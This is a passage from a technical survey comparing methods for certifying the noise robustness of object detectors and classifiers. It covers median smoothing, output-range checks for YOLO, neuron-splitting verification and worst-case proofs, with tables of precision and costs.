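If the order of the boxes changes between noisy copies, the program can take a median over coordinates of different objects. For example, if the detector finds a dog in only half of the copies, a car that is third in the list without the dog is fourth with it. To prevent this mixing, Chiang and colleagues group the boxes by class and by their position in a 3 × 3 grid, then sort them within each group. They also run a noise-removal network on each copy before detection, because they do not retrain the detector on noisy images.

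The table gives average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5, for the detector YOLOv3 on 5,000 COCO photographs.

| System | Average precision | Certified average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 48.7% | none |
| Medians, no noise removal | 9.5% | 0.4% |
| Medians, noise removal, no grouping | 21.5% | 1.2% |
| Medians, noise removal and grouping | 32.0% | 4.2% |

The complete system lost a third of the original precision, and the guaranteed part was very small. With Faster R-CNN instead of YOLOv3, the certified figure was only 1.5%, although Faster R-CNN performs slightly better without noise.

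The certified figure is a pessimistic lower limit because it assumes that every box an attacker might be able to add is a false alarm and uses only five confidence thresholds. When Chiang and colleagues attacked the system, they reduced the share of objects found by only 1.1%. Their attack took 20 steps and estimated the best direction from five noisy copies at a time, so a stronger attack might have reduced the share further. The true robustness lies between the certified figure and the attack result.

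As with voting, the guarantee covers only the combined system. A car would have to run its detector 2,000 times on every frame.

### Checking the full YOLO pipeline

Liu and colleagues leave the detector unchanged and, as in the noise test, assess how likely a random change is to make it miss an object. They do this by estimating the range of the network's raw outputs, rather than counting misses, and then checking whether any output in that range could lead to a miss.

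1. Estimate the range. The program runs the network on 30,000 noisy copies and records how far each output number strays from its value on the clean image. These deviations set the proportions of a box in the space of all outputs. It then runs 5,000 fresh copies and enlarges the box by a single factor until it contains all of their outputs too.

2. Check the removal of duplicates. An optimisation program looks for a candidate box that always has the right class, a high enough score and enough overlap with the object, whatever values the outputs take within their ranges. It also makes sure that non-maximum suppression could never delete this candidate in favour of a badly placed one. This step involves no sampling and takes 4.9 seconds per object on average.

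3. Refine the range. If the check fails, the optimisation program returns a combination of outputs that would cause a miss. The network may never produce that combination, because the ranges treat all the outputs as if they varied independently. With 2,000 more copies, the program estimates how far the combination is from anything the network does produce. If the distance is large enough, it removes a ball of that radius from the range and repeats step 2.

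If the check succeeds, the miss probability is at most 2%, with 98% confidence. Liu and colleagues allow only one refinement, because each one weakens the guarantee by about a percentage point. If the check still fails after that, the program reports "unsafe", which means only that it found no proof of safety.

The whole procedure takes 37,000 noisy copies per object. Liu and colleagues compare this with more than 11 million for one older sampling method and more than 100 million for another. Those methods need so many copies because they estimate thousands of quantities at once. The safety requirement concerns only one, the probability of a miss, so a better comparison is with counting misses. Counting gives the same guarantee, a miss probability of at most 2% with 98% confidence, after 194 copies without a miss. If the detector missed the object in none of the 37,000 copies, counting would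 limit the miss probability to about 0.01% with the same confidence.

The extra work yields a cautious lower limit on the IoU and shows which candidate box keeps the object in the final list, which engineers may find useful for diagnosis. For the verdict on a single pedestrian, counting takes less work and gives a stronger result.

The experiments covered eight YOLO models and 527 objects in 100 COCO photographs. The noise was uniform, with changes of up to one or two steps on the scale of 0 to 255, and a run took between 43 and 147 seconds on average, depending on the model. To check the certificates, Liu and colleagues ran each model on a million noisy copies per object. For the large model YOLO11x with changes of up to one step and τ = 0.5:

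| Result in a million noisy copies | Objects | Certified by the method |
|---|---|---|
| No miss | 390 | 94.9% |
| At least one miss | 137 | 2.9% |

The 137 objects include any that YOLO11x also misses on the clean image. The roughly four certificates in the second row may still be correct, since one miss in a million is well within the permitted 2%. Across all eight models and both noise levels, at least 98.6% of the certified objects had no misses.

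Liu and colleagues chose such weak noise because a few samples are enough to find a failure under stronger noise. Noise with σ = 0.01 is more than twice as strong as the stronger of their settings. But their search stopped at the first failure, so this does not mean that the detectors would exceed a limit of 1%.

In a brief test of Gaussian noise on 50 photographs, with a σ of about 0.0013 or 0.0026, 98% to 100% of the objects certified for YOLO11x withstood the noise.

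The experiments also tested a deliberate attack that kept each pixel value within the same limits. The lowest IoU that the attack achieved differed from the certified limit by 0.4 to 0.5 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. A guarantee that covers 98% of random changes evidently gives little protection against a change chosen to cause errors.

### Calculating the failure probability from the network

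*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) analyzes a classifier's internal computations to determine whether its answer stays the same with at least a given probability under Gaussian noise. Counting uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs.

Their method uses the simple structure of a common type of network. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum on if it is positive, or passes on zero if it is negative. If the program knew the sign of every sum, the whole network would reduce to a single linear formula, and the probability of a wrong answer would follow from the normal distribution, as it does for a flat boundary. For small noise, many of the signs are the same for every plausible noisy copy. The program deals with the others as follows:

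1. It encloses the classifier's winning margin between two linear functions of the pixel values. The lower function gives a lower limit on the probability of a right answer, and the upper function gives an upper limit.
2. If the required probability lies between the two limits, it picks a neuron whose sign is uncertain and treats the positive and negative cases separately. In each case the network is closer to linear, so the limits move closer together.
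3. It adds up the limits over all the cases. It stops with "yes" when the lower limit reaches the required probability and with "no" when the upper limit falls below it. Otherwise it splits another neuron.

In theory this always ends with the right verdict, but each split can double the number of cases, and an image network can have tens of thousands of neurons. The table shows how often each method reached a verdict within 120 seconds when the required probability was 95%. The BaB-prob results are from the better of two versions, which differ in how they choose the next neuron to split. PROVEN is an older method that uses linear limits without splitting, and PV splits the range of the inputs instead of the neurons.

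| Network | Input values | BaB-prob | PROVEN | PV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 2 hidden layers of 256 neurons | 784 | 100% | 70% | 33% |
| Handwritten digits, 10 hidden layers of 1,024 neurons | 784 | 57% | 7% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 convolutional layers with 16 channels | 3,072 | 100% | 87% | 27% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers with 32 channels | 3,072 | 33% | 3% | 0% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 48% | 10% | 92% |

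BaB-prob is the best of the three for images, while PV is better when there are only a few inputs. The last row comes from a benchmark in the 2025 edition of VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for programs that verify neural networks. On another benchmark from that edition, with larger CIFAR-100 classifiers, BaB-prob returned a verdict in 57% of cases.

None of these networks is close to a real detector. The example detector has 400 times as many input values as the CIFAR-10 networks, and its output passes through non-maximum suppression, which the method does not cover.

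The results also rest on sampling, because exact probabilities take a long time to calculate when the noise has thousands of dimensions. Wang and Tsiotras estimated them from random draws, with confidence above 99.99% in nearly all cases. Counting correct answers can give the same guarantee. If the classifier gets all of 180 noisy copies right, we can be 99.99% confident that its probability of being correct is at least 95%. Looking inside the network would be worthwhile if someone found a fast way to calculate the probabilities exactly, because the method could then confirm failure rates of one in a billion without billions of runs.

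### Proofs that cover every change

A proof of worst-case robustness would settle the noise requirement for bounded noise and rule out attacks within the same bound.

Most programs for such proofs calculate ranges of values layer by layer. If each pixel value can change by up to b, the program works out the lowest and highest value that each neuron in the first layer can take. It uses these ranges to find the ranges in the second layer, and continues until it has limits on the scores and box corners. If the object is still detected at the worst values within these limits, the proof is complete.

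The limits are safe but often much too wide. Suppose two neurons always have the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a program that uses only the two neurons' ranges calculates limits of −1 and 1. This extra width builds up from layer to layer. Exact methods avoid it, but the problem they solve is NP-complete, which means no known algorithm is fast in every case.

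Size is the other obstacle. Liu and colleagues estimate that even basic range calculations for a YOLO network with 640 × 640 colour images may need more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory. Existing proof tools for detectors, including the one in the runway study *Verification for Object Detection*, handle networks with two or three convolutional layers followed by two or three simpler ones, and they leave out non-maximum suppression.

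Liu and colleagues have made some progress on small detectors. They adapted the third step of their method to a six-layer runway detector and replaced the sampling with a mathematical lower limit on the distance, so the result holds for every change within the bound. This gave a higher guaranteed IoU than the range calculation alone.

A proof can only confirm a property that the network has, so better tools would not be enough. In tests by Robey and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier got barely 1% of the images right under deliberate attack, so no tool could have certified more than that. Developers who want a worst-case proof therefore have to train the network for it, which usually lowers accuracy on clean images somewhat.

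### Guarantees and costs compared

The first row describes the test for the example pedestrian detector. The costs of the other methods are those of the published experiments.

| Method | What it guarantees | For which system | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting misses in noisy copies | A miss probability of at most 1% for each tested pedestrian, with 95% confidence | The original detector | 299 to 1,312 copies per image, depending on the number of permitted misses |
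| Voting, Cohen and colleagues | The same answer for every change shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), with 99.9% confidence | A classifier that votes over noisy copies | 100,000 copies per image to calculate the radius; 100 or more per image in use |
| Medians, Chiang and colleagues | Certified boxes stay on their objects for every change shorter than 0.36, with 99.999% confidence in each limit | A detector that takes medians over noisy copies | 2,000 copies per image, in the test and in use |
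| Output ranges, Liu and colleagues | A miss probability of at most 2%, with 98% confidence | The original YOLO detector, including non-maximum suppression | 37,000 copies per object, plus about 5 seconds for each check of the duplicate removal |
| Splitting neurons, Wang and Tsiotras | The right answer with a probability of at least 95%, usually with more than 99.99% confidence | The original classifier, with up to 3,072 input values | Up to 120 seconds per image, often without a verdict for larger networks |
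| Worst-case proof | No miss for any change within the bound, with certainty | Small detectors without non-maximum suppression | Possibly more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory for a full YOLO network |
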